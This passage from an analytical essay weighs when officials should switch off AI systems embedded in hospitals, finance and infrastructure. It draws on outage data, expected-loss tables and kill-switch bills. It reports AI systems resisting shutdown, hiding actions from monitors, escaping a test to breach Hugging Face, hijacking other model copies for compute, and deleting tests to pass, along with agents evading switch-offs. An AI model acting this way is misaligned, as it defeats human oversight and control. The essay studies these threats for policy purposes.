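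OpenAI used the pause to have AI agents attack its own defences. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* quotes the company as saying that the agents found weaknesses in "almost every one" of the services that still had limited internet access. OpenAI might not otherwise have looked for these weaknesses. The pause seems to have disrupted mainly OpenAI itself, because the reports describe a halt to internal work rather than the loss of a product that customers relied on. It therefore provides little evidence about knock-on effects.

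### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Researchers have better measurements of lost output from an earlier, milder interruption. On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country until 28 April. People in neighbouring countries kept their access, so researchers could use them as a comparison group.

The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. In their first paper, published in 2023, they estimated that Italian developers' output fell by about half over the first two working days of the ban and then recovered. Searches for tools that disguise a user's location rose sharply, which suggests that many Italians got around the block.

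*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, a 2024 paper by the same researchers, covered more people, over 36,000 users, and the finding changed. After losing ChatGPT, less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. Beginners may have been spending a lot of time on its poor suggestions. The dramatic early figure is therefore not a sound estimate of the effect of a switch-off. ChatGPT was also only four months old at the time, and few companies had built anything important on it.

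A team led by the accounting researcher Jeremy Bertomeu used the same ban to study share prices. Italian companies more exposed to generative AI had returns about 9 percent lower than less exposed ones during the ban. That gap is too large to be the value of four weeks' lost work. If a company is worth 15 years of its profits, losing a month's profit would reduce its value by only about half a percent. Investors may have feared a permanent ban or stricter rules for AI in Italy, or something else may have affected those companies in the same month.

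### When the service simply goes down

AI services also fail by accident, usually for a few hours. Qiang Cheng, Pengkai Lin and Yue Zhao compared share trading during ChatGPT outages with trading at other times. Trading volume fell during outages, especially for companies that had just released news, presumably because some investors were using ChatGPT to interpret it. This is good evidence that people depend on ChatGPT, but trading less for a few hours does them little obvious harm.

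Outages can also affect the services that users would switch to. On 4 June 2024 ChatGPT, Claude and the AI search service Perplexity all had problems on the same morning. TechCrunch suggested that users who couldn't reach ChatGPT might have overloaded the other two, which would make this a small case of contagion, but none of the companies confirmed it. In November 2025 ChatGPT and Claude went down together again, this time because both depended on Cloudflare, a company that manages internet traffic, which had failed. Contagion and a shared cause are as easy to confuse here as they are with banks, and either can leave users without a working backup.

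The manual fallback can also get worse while nobody is using it. A 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* followed doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations without the AI, doctors found at least one growth in 28 percent of patients before its introduction and in 22 percent afterwards. The doctors may have lost some skill by relying on the software. But this was not a randomised trial, and the mix of patients or the doctors' workload may also have changed. If the effect is real, a switch-off does more damage the longer the AI is in use, even if the AI's job stays the same.

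### The CrowdStrike failure

The best-measured sudden loss of embedded software involved security software, not a chatbot. CrowdStrike's software runs deep inside other organisations' Windows computers. On 19 July 2024 the company sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million machines, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but machines that had already crashed often couldn't receive the correction. Staff had to restart many of them by hand and delete a file, which took some organisations days.

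Hospitals were among the customers. Mass General Brigham, a large Boston hospital group, cancelled non-urgent appointments and operations that day but kept its emergency departments open. Researchers at the University of California San Diego, led by the physician Jeffrey Tully, measured the wider damage. They were already monitoring which hospital services were reachable over the internet, so they could count the ones that went offline that morning.

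Of the 2,232 American hospitals in the study, 759 (34 percent) had at least one service go down. Roughly a fifth of the failed services were directly involved in patient care, such as health records, medical imaging or fetal monitoring. Most were back within six hours, though a small share took more than two days.

CrowdStrike rejected the study, objecting that the researchers hadn't confirmed that the affected hospitals used its software, and that a separate failure at Microsoft's cloud service had begun only hours earlier. These are fair criticisms of the exact figure, but the timing of so many simultaneous failures makes it hard to doubt that CrowdStrike caused a large part of them. A more important limitation is that the study counted services, not patients, so it doesn't show whether anyone received worse treatment, and hospitals have paper procedures for such outages.

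Insurance analysts at Parametrix estimated that the failure cost the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, about $5.4 billion in direct losses. Health care had the largest share, at nearly $2 billion. The analysts modeled these losses rather than taking them from the companies' accounts, but even a figure several times higher would be far below the losses people fear from a banking crisis.

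Withdrawing an AI model would usually be less disruptive than the CrowdStrike outage, since the user's computer would still work and would only get an error message from the missing service. Hospitals also had no equivalent of Opus 4.8 to turn to that morning. But the outage shows that disruption can continue after the supplier restores the service. CrowdStrike fixed its mistake in little more than an hour, but Delta Air Lines was still cancelling flights five days later because its crew-assignment system had fallen too far behind.

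## Which way would uncertainty push an emergency decision about an embedded AI system?

Officials have a reason to leave an AI system on if they don't know who depends on it, and a reason to switch it off if they don't know how dangerous it is. In an emergency they are likely to know neither, so uncertainty alone doesn't favour either choice. In practice, they will probably be too slow to switch off a deeply embedded system and may be too quick to switch off a new one.

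### An emergency before dawn

O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, imagine an emergency of this kind. An AI model with internet access has been on sale for a week. Between one and two in the morning, about 15 percent of its answers have nothing to do with what users asked, and the share doubles over the next hour. An automatic limit cuts off all but a few essential customers. By five, the security team has worked out that something is replacing customers' requests with ones about biology, but doesn't know the cause. The chief executive is asleep, so the team's leader shuts the model down without waiting for approval. Later tests show that a user had asked one copy of the model to develop an antiviral drug, and that this copy had hijacked the others to get more computing power.

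The decision is fairly easy because few organisations can come to rely on a model in a week. After two years, the team leader would have the same incomplete evidence and the same few hours to decide, but she would also have to worry about hospitals, banks and power companies that might need the model.

She would have no list of them. The developer knows its direct customers but not everyone who uses their products. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI security in critical infrastructure, also describes "shadow AI", which staff use without approval or any record. An engineer might diagnose faults with a public chatbot and never tell the employer. Unlike a loan between banks, such dependence may not appear in anyone's records.

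### Two unknown losses

Suppose switching the system off causes a loss of 10 if the disruption stays contained and 1,000 if it cascades, the same losses as in the earlier example of a failing firm. Leaving it on causes no loss if the system is safe and a loss of 10,000 if it is dangerous.

| | System is safe | System is dangerous |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Switch it off | 10, or 1,000 with a cascade | 10, or 1,000 with a cascade |
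| Leave it on | 0 | 10,000 |

If the chance of a cascade is 5 percent, switching the system off has an expected loss of 59.5. Leaving it on has an expected loss of 10,000*q*, where *q* is the chance that the system is dangerous. Switching off therefore has the lower expected loss when *q* is above 59.5/10,000, or about 0.6 percent.

The official doesn't need a precise estimate of the chance of a cascade. If her advisers put it anywhere between 1 and 30 percent, the break-even chance that the system is dangerous is between 0.2 and 3.1 percent. Across that range, she should switch the system off if she thinks the chance of danger is 5 percent and leave it on if she thinks it is 0.1 percent. Even if a cascade were certain, a more than 10 percent chance of danger would justify switching the system off.

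These results depend heavily on the figures of 1,000 and 10,000, which would both be guesses in a real emergency. The next table varies them and keeps the chance of a cascade at 5 percent.

| Guessed cost of a cascade | Guessed cost of the danger | Break-even chance of danger | Worst-case rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.6% | Switch off |
| 1,000 | 900 | 6.6% | Leave on |
| 20,000 | 10,000 | 10% | Leave on |
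| 20,000 | 100,000 | 1% | Switch off |

Minimax regret gives the same answer as the worst-case rule in every row. When a bank rescue has a known price and reliably works, the worst-case rule compares the unknown loss with that price. For an embedded AI system, it compares two guesses, so anyone can change the answer by describing a worse disaster on one side.

Officials can guess that very large harm would follow from either leaving an embedded AI system on or shutting it off. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which argues that states have a legal duty to regulate AI, warns of catastrophe if people lose control of an advanced system. It also warns that shutting down AI built into power grids, communications and finance might bring "civilizational-disrupting costs". The precautionary principle would therefore lead an official to switch the system off or leave it on, depending on which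 danger the official applied it to.

Steel's consistency test requires the same standard of evidence for both dangers. In the imagined emergency, the hijacked requests are a sign that something dangerous is already happening. Someone arguing to leave the system on should have to offer comparable evidence, such as a named hospital that can't dispense drugs without it. Uncertainty about what a shutdown would break is too weak a reason to leave the system on, just as uncertainty about its safety is too weak a reason to shut it down.

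Switching off might also fail to remove the danger. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that stopping one system may not stop the wider process it belongs to, because people and other software may already be acting on its output. If switching off had a one-in-ten chance of preventing the harm, the break-even chance of danger would rise from 0.6 percent to about 6 percent. With Fable 5, the chance of preventing the harm may have been low, if Anthropic was right that attackers could get the same help from other models. As with a rescue that might not work, the worst-case rule then favours doing nothing, because the worst result of switching off is both a cascade and the full harm, 11,000 in total.

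### Choices between on and off

O'Brien and colleagues want developers to have options ready that are milder than a full shutdown, such as blocking particular users, limiting how often people use the model, removing some of its abilities or banning it from high-stakes work. They expect a shutdown to harm customers more than these measures would, and to cause deaths in some industries.

Suppose that restricting the model would cause a loss of 5, trigger no cascade and remove 80 percent of the danger. With the original figures, restriction has the lowest expected loss when the chance of danger is between about 0.06 and 2.7 percent. If the official can't restrict the model, she should switch the system off at 0.6 percent. If she can, she should act much sooner but wait for stronger evidence before switching the system off. This fits O'Brien and colleagues' advice to set a low threshold for gentle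 responses and a high one for shutdown.

A restriction works only if the developer can enforce it. Anthropic couldn't, so the order against Fable 5 led to a complete switch-off. In another of O'Brien and colleagues' scenarios, a company considers keeping its model on for trusted customers, then realises that attackers could break into those customers' accounts. A developer that has published a model for anyone to download has little power to restrict or withdraw it.

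### What officials can undo

A developer that keeps a copy of its model can turn the service back on after a shutdown. O'Brien and colleagues list several forms of shutdown, including taking the model off the market, cutting power to its computers and destroying its data. In an emergency, officials rarely have a reason to choose destruction over a reversible shutdown, unless they fear that someone will steal the model or restart it.

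Switching a system off is less risky if it can be switched back on, but that doesn't undo the damage from the outage, as Delta found after the CrowdStrike failure. Leaving the system on is also reversible until it does serious harm. The 0.6 percent threshold doesn't account for this, because it is calculated as if a dangerous system left on today would certainly do its full damage.

Suppose instead that two days of investigation would settle whether the system is dangerous, and that a dangerous system has a 20 percent chance of doing its damage in those two days. Officials will switch off a dangerous system by the end of the investigation either way. If *q* is the chance that the system is dangerous, leaving it on during the investigation has an expected cost of about 2,060*q*. Switching it off at once costs 59.5, which is worthwhile only if *q* is above 2.9 percent.

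But if a two-day outage has only a 1 percent chance of causing a cascade, and a longer one has a 5 percent chance, the threshold for switching off during the investigation falls to about 1 percent. Organisations that can't manage without the system will complain during a short outage, so officials may also learn which organisations depend on it, which they wouldn't learn by leaving it on.

Officials may not be able to count on a short outage, though. Someone has to make the case for switching a system off, but once it is off, someone has to vouch for its safety before it returns. Fable 5 came back only after Anthropic had added a stricter filter. O'Brien and colleagues want an "extremely high bar" for bringing back a model that has proved capable of catastrophic failure. That is sensible, but officials will hesitate more to suspend a system if they expect the suspension to last for months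 rather than a weekend.

### Pressure to leave the system on

An official who switches a system off causes disruption within minutes, and everyone knows who did it. The danger of leaving it on is still a forecast, which experts may dispute. If the harm does occur, investigators may not be able to trace it to the system.

The next table adds blame to the original example. In the second row, the official expects some blame for any switch-off and discounts the blame for harm because it would be hard to trace. In the third row, the public has already seen the system do serious harm, so nobody would criticise her for switching it off.

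| | Blame for switching off | Blame if she leaves it on and it does harm | She switches off above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No fear of blame | 0 | 0 | 0.6% |
| Disputed warning | 100 | 1,000 | 1.5% |
| After a visible incident | 0 | 40,000 | 0.1% |

The danger to the public is the same in all three rows, but the amount of evidence she needs before acting varies more than tenfold. Before any harm is visible, omission bias adds to her reluctance.

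Users will add to the pressure. *Can't we just unplug it?*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay prompted by a question from British Foreign Office staff, covers six properties that make a system hard to turn off, such as running in many places at once or copying itself. According to the essay, the first serious obstacle is likely to be damage to the people and services that rely on the system. Anyone who would lose a livelihood or a comfort has a reason to resist a shutdown, so it may be hard to agree on who the "we" in the title is.

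The essay also predicts that emotional attachment could matter as much as money. There is some evidence for this from August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT. Users who were fond of the old model protested, and the company restored it for paying customers within days. But OpenAI gave up little by doing so, and a company that believed its model was dangerous might have resisted longer.

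Hendrycks and colleagues (2023) think in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* that dependence on AI could weaken control before an emergency starts. If AI becomes part of power grids or the internet, people may not want a quick way to deactivate it, because an easy off switch would make those services less reliable, for example if someone used it by mistake. Hendrycks and colleagues also expect people to lose the skills they would need to work without AI.

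Their argument concerns future systems, and the evidence so far supports only a weaker version of it. Dependence on Claude slowed the Pentagon's removal of it, but the department still took it out of most of its work. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly point out that an organisation can keep the legal authority and the technical means to stop a system and still find it very hard to do so, because it has no workable alternative.

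Developers have their own reasons to hesitate, since a shutdown reduces their revenue, damages their reputation, and may send customers to a less cautious rival. O'Brien and colleagues note that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because it sent offensive messages, and that Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientists, after three days because it made things up. Few customers could have built anything on either model in that time. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will be less willing to withdraw models that many other products rely on.

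### Pressure to switch it off

Good fallbacks make switching off an embedded AI system easier to justify. If they reduced the chance of a cascade from 5 percent to 0.5 percent, the break-even chance of danger would fall from 0.6 percent to about 0.15 percent.

Officials may also act too readily if the people harmed are not their own voters. A government has little electoral reason to worry about hospitals in another country. The American order against Fable 5 also cut off British users, and Financial Institutions News' *BoE suggests AI “kill switch” needed* (2026) called it a "regulatory kill switch". The order named only foreign nationals, so American officials may have expected most of the disruption to happen abroad.

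Some critics expect regulators to be too cautious even at home. The economist Milton Friedman argued this about medicines. If a regulator approves a drug that kills people, the victims are easy to identify, but if she delays a drug that would have saved people, hardly anyone knows who they were. AI would fit this pattern if the harm from a model were dramatic and the benefits of keeping it on were spread thinly over millions of users. Anthropic expressed a similar fear when it complained that regulators could recall any new model over a narrow jailbreak, though it has an obvious interest in avoiding recalls.

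Even correct decisions could produce many false alarms. With the original figures, officials could switch off 167 safe systems for each dangerous one and the public would still benefit overall. But few customers would build anything important on systems that kept being switched off, and the calculation leaves out that lost value. O'Brien and colleagues add that staff who see too many false alarms start to ignore them. They also warn that setting the threshold too high could allow a real catastrophe.

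The opposing pressures probably apply to different systems. A new model has few dependent users and a ready fallback, so officials can switch it off with little risk to themselves. A system that runs hospitals or military operations has powerful defenders, and switching it off would cause obvious disruption. The two American cases in 2026 fit this pattern, though they differed in too many other ways to prove it. Officials should demand more evidence before switching off a deeply embedded system, because the public would lose more. But fear of blame is likely to make them demand too much evidence, at least until the system does visible harm.

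### Switching off AI in financial markets

Switching off an AI system that trades in financial markets could cause the same forced sales that make bank failures dangerous. *AI and financial stability* (Danielsson, 2025) describes two ways such a system could respond to a shock. It could buy as prices fall, which would steady the market, or sell before everyone else does, which would make the crash worse.

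Suppose five AI systems do most of the trading in a bond market, and in a crash three of them are buying and two are selling. Turning off the two sellers would help, but turning off all five would also remove the main buyers, and funds that urgently needed cash would have to accept much lower prices. Danielsson thinks AI could shorten crises from days or weeks to minutes or hours, which would give regulators very little time to work out which systems were selling.

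Regulators have suggested suspending AI systems that create too much risk, as exchanges suspend trading in a crash. Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *How the Financial Authorities Can Respond to AI Threats to Financial Stability*, suspect that suspension is less workable than the authorities believe, because nobody may know how the financial system would function without an important AI system. This is uncertainty about contagion again, and here it favours leaving the system on. They don't estimate the damage, so they give a good reason to study these dependencies but don't show that switching the system off would be worse than the crash.

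Danielsson and Uthemann would rather have central banks commit in advance to stepping in when prices fall by a set amount. If AI systems treat that promise as credible, they have no reason to adopt strategies that pay off only when prices fall further. The promise is a form of rescue, and Danielsson and Uthemann accept that a badly designed one would encourage more risk-taking.

The Bank of England was considering kill switches in 2026, but the two available reports describe different designs. Computer Weekly describes a mechanism that would limit or stop trading across the whole market if faulty AI caused a crash. Financial Institutions News describes a possible requirement for firms to build switches into their own AI. Danielsson and Uthemann's objection is stronger against the second design, because a switch inside one bank's AI removes a single trader while the others carry on, whereas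 a market-wide halt stops buyers and sellers together. But a halt would prevent firms that need cash from selling assets until trading resumes.

### When waiting makes both choices worse

Waiting can make it more damaging both to switch the system off and to leave it on. O'Brien and colleagues expect dependence to grow as more people adopt a model and use it for more sensitive work. If the model is also doing unnoticed harm, that harm builds up too.

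Suppose officials wait three months, and by then the chance of a cascade has risen from 5 to 15 percent. If the system is dangerous, it has also done half its damage, so switching it off can prevent a loss of only 5,000. The break-even chance of danger is now 3.2 percent, about five times what it was. The argument for switching the system off looks much weaker, even though both choices have worse consequences than three months earlier. An official who compares only future losses could keep putting off the decision, and her reasons for delay would seem better each time.

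Waiting is more useful if people spend the time preparing. Suppose a month's work on fallbacks would reduce the chance of a cascade from 5 to 1 percent, and a dangerous system has a 10 percent chance of doing its damage during that month. If officials intend to switch the system off either way, they do better to wait when the chance that the system is dangerous is below about 4 percent, and otherwise to act at once. On this reasoning, the Pentagon's six-month deadline makes sense only if officials thought Claude was unlikely to fail them in the meantime.

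Officials can also stop dependence from growing while they investigate. O'Brien and colleagues' list of restrictions includes caps on the number of users and products companies build on a model. A temporary ban on new users and new products would not disrupt anyone who already relies on the system.

Delay is most dangerous if the system can copy itself to other computers. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes shutting down AI that is confined to data centres as "relatively technically straightforward". It is unclear whether anyone could shut down a system that had spread widely across personal computers. The paper suggests studying last-resort measures such as cutting off parts of the electricity grid, which would also interrupt many services that do not use AI.

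## What would reduce the uncertainty before an emergency?

An official with a few hours to decide whether to switch off an embedded AI system has to rely mostly on information gathered beforehand. She needs to know who depends on the system, what they would use instead, and whether anyone can stop it without stopping much else. By December 2026, lawmakers had concentrated on who may order a shutdown and had done much less to supply that information.

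A kill switch is any technical means of cutting off access to a technology. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) lists what someone ordering its use would have to know: where the incident is coming from, the least disruptive way to stop it, who controls that mechanism and how to reach them. The person giving the order would also need a way to check that it worked.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

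The most detailed American proposal is the House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Department of Homeland Security would require large AI companies to be able to shut down their systems, and could order a shutdown in an emergency. The companies would carry out the orders themselves, and Anadolu notes that the department would get no direct access to their servers.

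The bill covers a system if the computing used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. The company must also offer the system to outsiders and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. If the revenue test applies to each model separately, it leaves out every model in its first calendar year. Fable 5, for example, came out in June 2026, so it had no revenue in 2025. The department could change the definitions by rule, but as written the bill best fits established systems, which are usually the most disruptive to switch off.

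The department could issue an emergency order only after determining that one of these incidents had occurred outside structured testing:

- The system sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It hid a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- Its unintended conduct killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million of economic damage.
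- It pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions without permission.

Officials would therefore need evidence that something had already gone wrong, which is close to the standard Steel would require. But the last trigger is very broad. A coding assistant that deletes a test to make its program pass is arguably pursuing an unintended goal. The main protection against overreaction is that any order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident".

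The triggers also leave gaps. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered it. A jailbreak by a human user, the government's reason for the Fable 5 directive, doesn't clearly fit any of the triggers either. The bill would leave export-control law unchanged, so the government could use that law again. Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's complaint about this use of export controls, which is that the government has enormous power over advanced AI and no coherent standard for using it.

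### Where the bill deals with disruption

The bill mentions disruption only in its instructions for writing the rules. The department must consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. It must also consider requiring graduated responses, such as slowing the system, disabling one of its abilities, or moving dependent work to a backup or an earlier version. But the bill doesn't oblige the department to require any fallback.

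The clause on emergency orders mentions neither backups nor disruption. An official could shut down a system that hundreds of hospitals use and satisfy that clause by weighing only how serious and urgent the incident was. She might also know little about those hospitals, because companies would have 15 days to report an incident and the bill doesn't require the report to identify customers. Once the department issues an order, the company would have to tell users, where practicable, how the order might affect them.

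A better version of the AI bill would require companies to keep a current list of customers that run critical services, and require the secretary to state what disruption she expects before she gives an order. The systemic risk exception in American banking law already requires a finding of expected harm and a later audit. As written, the AI bill would require the secretary to tell Congress about the incident, the company and the action she ordered, but not about the damage the order caused.

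The bill offers limited protection against a mistaken order. A company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and she then has five days to answer. If she doesn't answer, the request fails. The order stays in force during this time, so an unnecessary shutdown could last a week before the request is decided. The company can also go to a federal appeals court, but the bill gives the company's customers neither right. The bill also sets no expiry date for orders. If orders lapsed after three days unless the secretary renewed them, mistakes would do less harm, and officials might be less afraid to act early.

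Companies that broke the rules could face fines of up to $2 million a day, or up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. If a company earns $500 million a year from a model, even the lower maximum exceeds its daily revenue of about $1.4 million. If it earns $50 billion a year, the higher one is about 15 percent of daily revenue. That company might prefer to pay for a few days rather than comply, though the attorney general could also ask a court to enforce the order.

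### False confidence and misuse

In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), the technology analyst Adam Thierer predicts that companies would do only the legal minimum, which would create "a sort of false baseline of safety". This is a serious objection to a rule that tests only whether the switch works. A company could pass every inspection even if its customers could not manage without the model, and officials might wrongly assume that a working switch was safe to use.

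Thierer also thinks the government is more likely to misuse the power than to use it to stop an emergency. A federal judge has ruled that the government unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for speaking out, so the concern has some basis. But the bill's triggers and right of appeal would restrain officials more than the export-control directive seems to have done.

CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* argues that compulsory kill switches would threaten the security of critical infrastructure. The Clipper Chip, which the US government promoted in the 1990s, was an encryption device with a built-in way for officials to read messages. The danger seems modest for models that run on the developer's own servers, because developers can already turn them off, as Anthropic did within hours. The objection is stronger for AI on a customer's own machines. Mondaq's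 *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* explains that a switch there needs some form of outside access, which an attacker might also use to disable a power company's software.

The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in early January. Democrats had won control of both chambers for the next session, but Trump had threatened before the election to veto their legislation (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*).

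### Other shutdown powers

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would leave the decision to the company. Developers know their direct customers better than a government department does, but they lose money and reputation when they withdraw a product. Kennedy tried to fast-track the bill on 16 September 2026 and Senator Rand Paul blocked him, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, and proposed a committee to study the risks first. Kennedy objected to the delay. Congress could pass the bill and study the risks at the same time, since a study of which medical services depend on which models would be useful whether or not the bill passed.

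Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions created an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The secretary could therefore act before any harm occurred. OpenAI's pause in training suggests that stopping development would also disrupt fewer outsiders than withdrawing a model already in use.

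Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model where this is "necessary and appropriate". The Commission can fine a provider that refuses up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's original timetable, the Commission could use these powers from 2 August 2026.

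The words "necessary and appropriate" allow the Commission to weigh disruption, and EU law generally requires measures to be proportionate. But Article 93 doesn't explicitly require the Commission to consider the harm to users. The Act treats the number of users as one sign that a model poses a systemic risk, and presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once it has 10,000 registered business users there. An official could use that number to estimate how many businesses might notice a withdrawal, but not how many could manage without the model.

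California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down fully and, when doing so, to take into account, as appropriate, the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. Two years later, he ordered a panel of experts to consider a kill switch, according to The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026). The bill's disruption clause would be a useful starting point, but it didn't require developers to find out which infrastructure relied on their models.

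| | Who decides | Duty to weigh disruption | Information about who depends on the model | Status in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security secretary | When writing the rules | No duty to collect it before an order | In committee |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Only through general tests of necessity and proportionality | Numbers of users | Law |
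| SB 1047 | Developer | During a shutdown, "as appropriate" | No duty to collect it | Vetoed in 2024 |

A British MP proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to guard against AI that escapes human control. In September 2026 the government rejected calls for a kill switch, according to *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026). A British switch would not have helped the British customers who lost Fable 5 because of an American order. Since most leading AI suppliers are American, Britain may gain more from preparing for another government to switch off a system than from building its own switch.

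### Can anyone carry out the order?

Even a clear legal power is of little use if officials cannot quickly stop the system. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University report, that neither federal nor state officials could quickly and lawfully cut the electricity to an AI system that had escaped control.

In one example, a mid-sized firm licenses a developer's model, retrains it for cyber operations and runs it in a rented part of a data centre. Over several weeks, the system breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, while feeding the firm false records. The developer can't switch the system off because it has no control over the retrained version. The data centre's operator could, but if it refuses, officials have to go to court, which takes time. Cutting the grid connection might not work, since backup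 power kept data centres running in two recent events after they lost their connection.

The AI Kill Switch Act would probably not help here. A mid-sized firm is unlikely to earn $500 million a year from such a system, and an order to the developer would achieve nothing. Colgan and colleagues object that current proposals settle who should decide to stop a system but not how to carry out the decision. Their analysis covers only American law, and they accept that pulling the plug is unlikely to work if a system can move elsewhere faster than people can find it.

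Poor preparation can also make a switch-off more damaging. Colgan and colleagues call cutting the power the least precise and most costly response. If the building also hosts a payroll company and a hospital's records, those services may go down too. Officials who have never worked out how to reach the right operator may have to choose between cutting the power and doing nothing.

Some companies sell more precise tools. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes one from the software company MuleSoft that can halt a single request, a single AI agent or, in an emergency, a whole company's account. With such a tool, an official could stop one faulty agent at a bank and leave the others running, if she knows which one is at fault.

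### Keeping a record of who depends on what

Financial regulators have done the most to record who depends on which technology supplier. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of their technology contracts. For services that support critical or important functions, firms must record what an official considering a switch-off would want to know: how easily they could replace the supplier, whether they have an exit plan and what would happen if the service stopped.

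In November 2025 European supervisors used the registers to name 19 critical suppliers, which they now oversee directly. The list included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but no company that mainly develops AI models. This oversight may give some protection to firms that use AI models through those clouds, but a cloud company can keep its own servers running and still lose access to a model if the developer withdraws it.

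Britain has a similar scheme for suppliers that the Treasury designates as critical to finance. They must map the people and technology behind their services, rehearse with customers how they would respond to incidents, and plan for an orderly end to each service. The last duty would be especially useful for AI, because it means planning for a switch-off. But in January 2026 a parliamentary committee complained that the Treasury had not yet designated any supplier, and it also wanted regulators to run AI-specific stress tests. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would extend the idea beyond finance by letting regulators designate critical suppliers to services such as energy, transport and health care.

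In the earlier example, advisers put the chance of a cascade between 1 and 30 percent, so the break-even chance of danger could be anywhere from 0.2 to 3.1 percent. Suppose a good register narrows the chance of a cascade to between 3 and 7 percent. The break-even chance would then be between 0.4 and 0.8 percent. An official who thinks there is a 2 percent chance that the system is dangerous could not have decided before, but now she knows she should switch it off.

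A register can still miss a lot, such as an engineer's use of a public chatbot without telling anyone, and it may be out of date within months. A weakness that banks share may also not be visible in any one bank's register. If forty banks each name the same rival model as their alternative, each plan looks sensible on its own, but the rival may not have enough computing power for all forty at once. A regulator can find this problem only by combining the registers, and would have to guard the result carefully because it would show an attacker which supplier to disable.

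### What a fallback is worth

A fallback is safe only if an organisation has tested it and can use it immediately. Suppose fallbacks reduce a cascade's loss from 1,000 to 100 and everything else in the earlier example stays the same.

| | System is safe | System is dangerous |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Switch it off, no fallback | 10, or 1,000 with a cascade | 10, or 1,000 with a cascade |
| Switch it off, fallback ready | 10, or 100 with a cascade | 10, or 100 with a cascade |
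| Leave it on | 0 | 10,000 |

If the chance of a cascade is 5 percent, the expected cost of switching off falls from 59.5 to 14.5, so the official should act when the chance of danger is above about 0.15 percent, instead of 0.6 percent.

A fallback also helps when she would otherwise have left the system on. If the chance of danger is 0.4 percent, leaving it on has an expected loss of 40. Switching it off without a fallback has an expected loss of 59.5, so she accepts the danger. With a fallback, she can switch it off and reduce the expected loss to 14.5.

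These gains depend on the fallback working. If it fails half the time, the average loss in a cascade is 550 and the expected loss from switching off is 37, which halves the benefit. An earlier version of the same model may also share the fault that caused the alarm. If Anthropic was right that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5, moving customers to one of those models kept them working but removed little of the danger.

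Easy access to substitute models protects a hospital, but it can also help a rogue agent survive a switch-off. In *AI 'kill switch' could shut internet*, the law professor Thinh Nguyen explains that an agent consists of a model and a harness, a small program that gives it memory and instructions. If one company cuts off the harness, the harness can connect to another company's model and carry on. If switching off had only a one-in-ten chance of preventing the harm, the break-even chance of danger would be about 1.5 percent with fallbacks and 6 percent without them. Fallbacks are still worth having, but the official needs stronger evidence of danger than when the switch works reliably.

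Organisations may not pay for enough of this protection. A hospital that keeps paper procedures and trained staff bears the whole cost, but nearby hospitals also benefit because they don't have to take its emergency patients. This is a reason to make fallbacks compulsory for critical services. The AI Kill Switch Act comes close to this by directing the department to consider moving dependent work to a backup. But the company that sells the model would have to comply, and only the hospital can make sure that its nurses still know how to work without the model.

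### Rehearsing the switch-off

Gary Stern and Ron Feldman of the Minneapolis Fed proposed similar preparation for banks in their 2004 book *Too Big to Fail*. They argued that a promise never to rescue a bank won't be believable until officials have less reason to fear contagion. Among other reforms, they wanted regulators to simulate the failure of a large bank, find out who would lose money or services, and fix the problems before a real failure.

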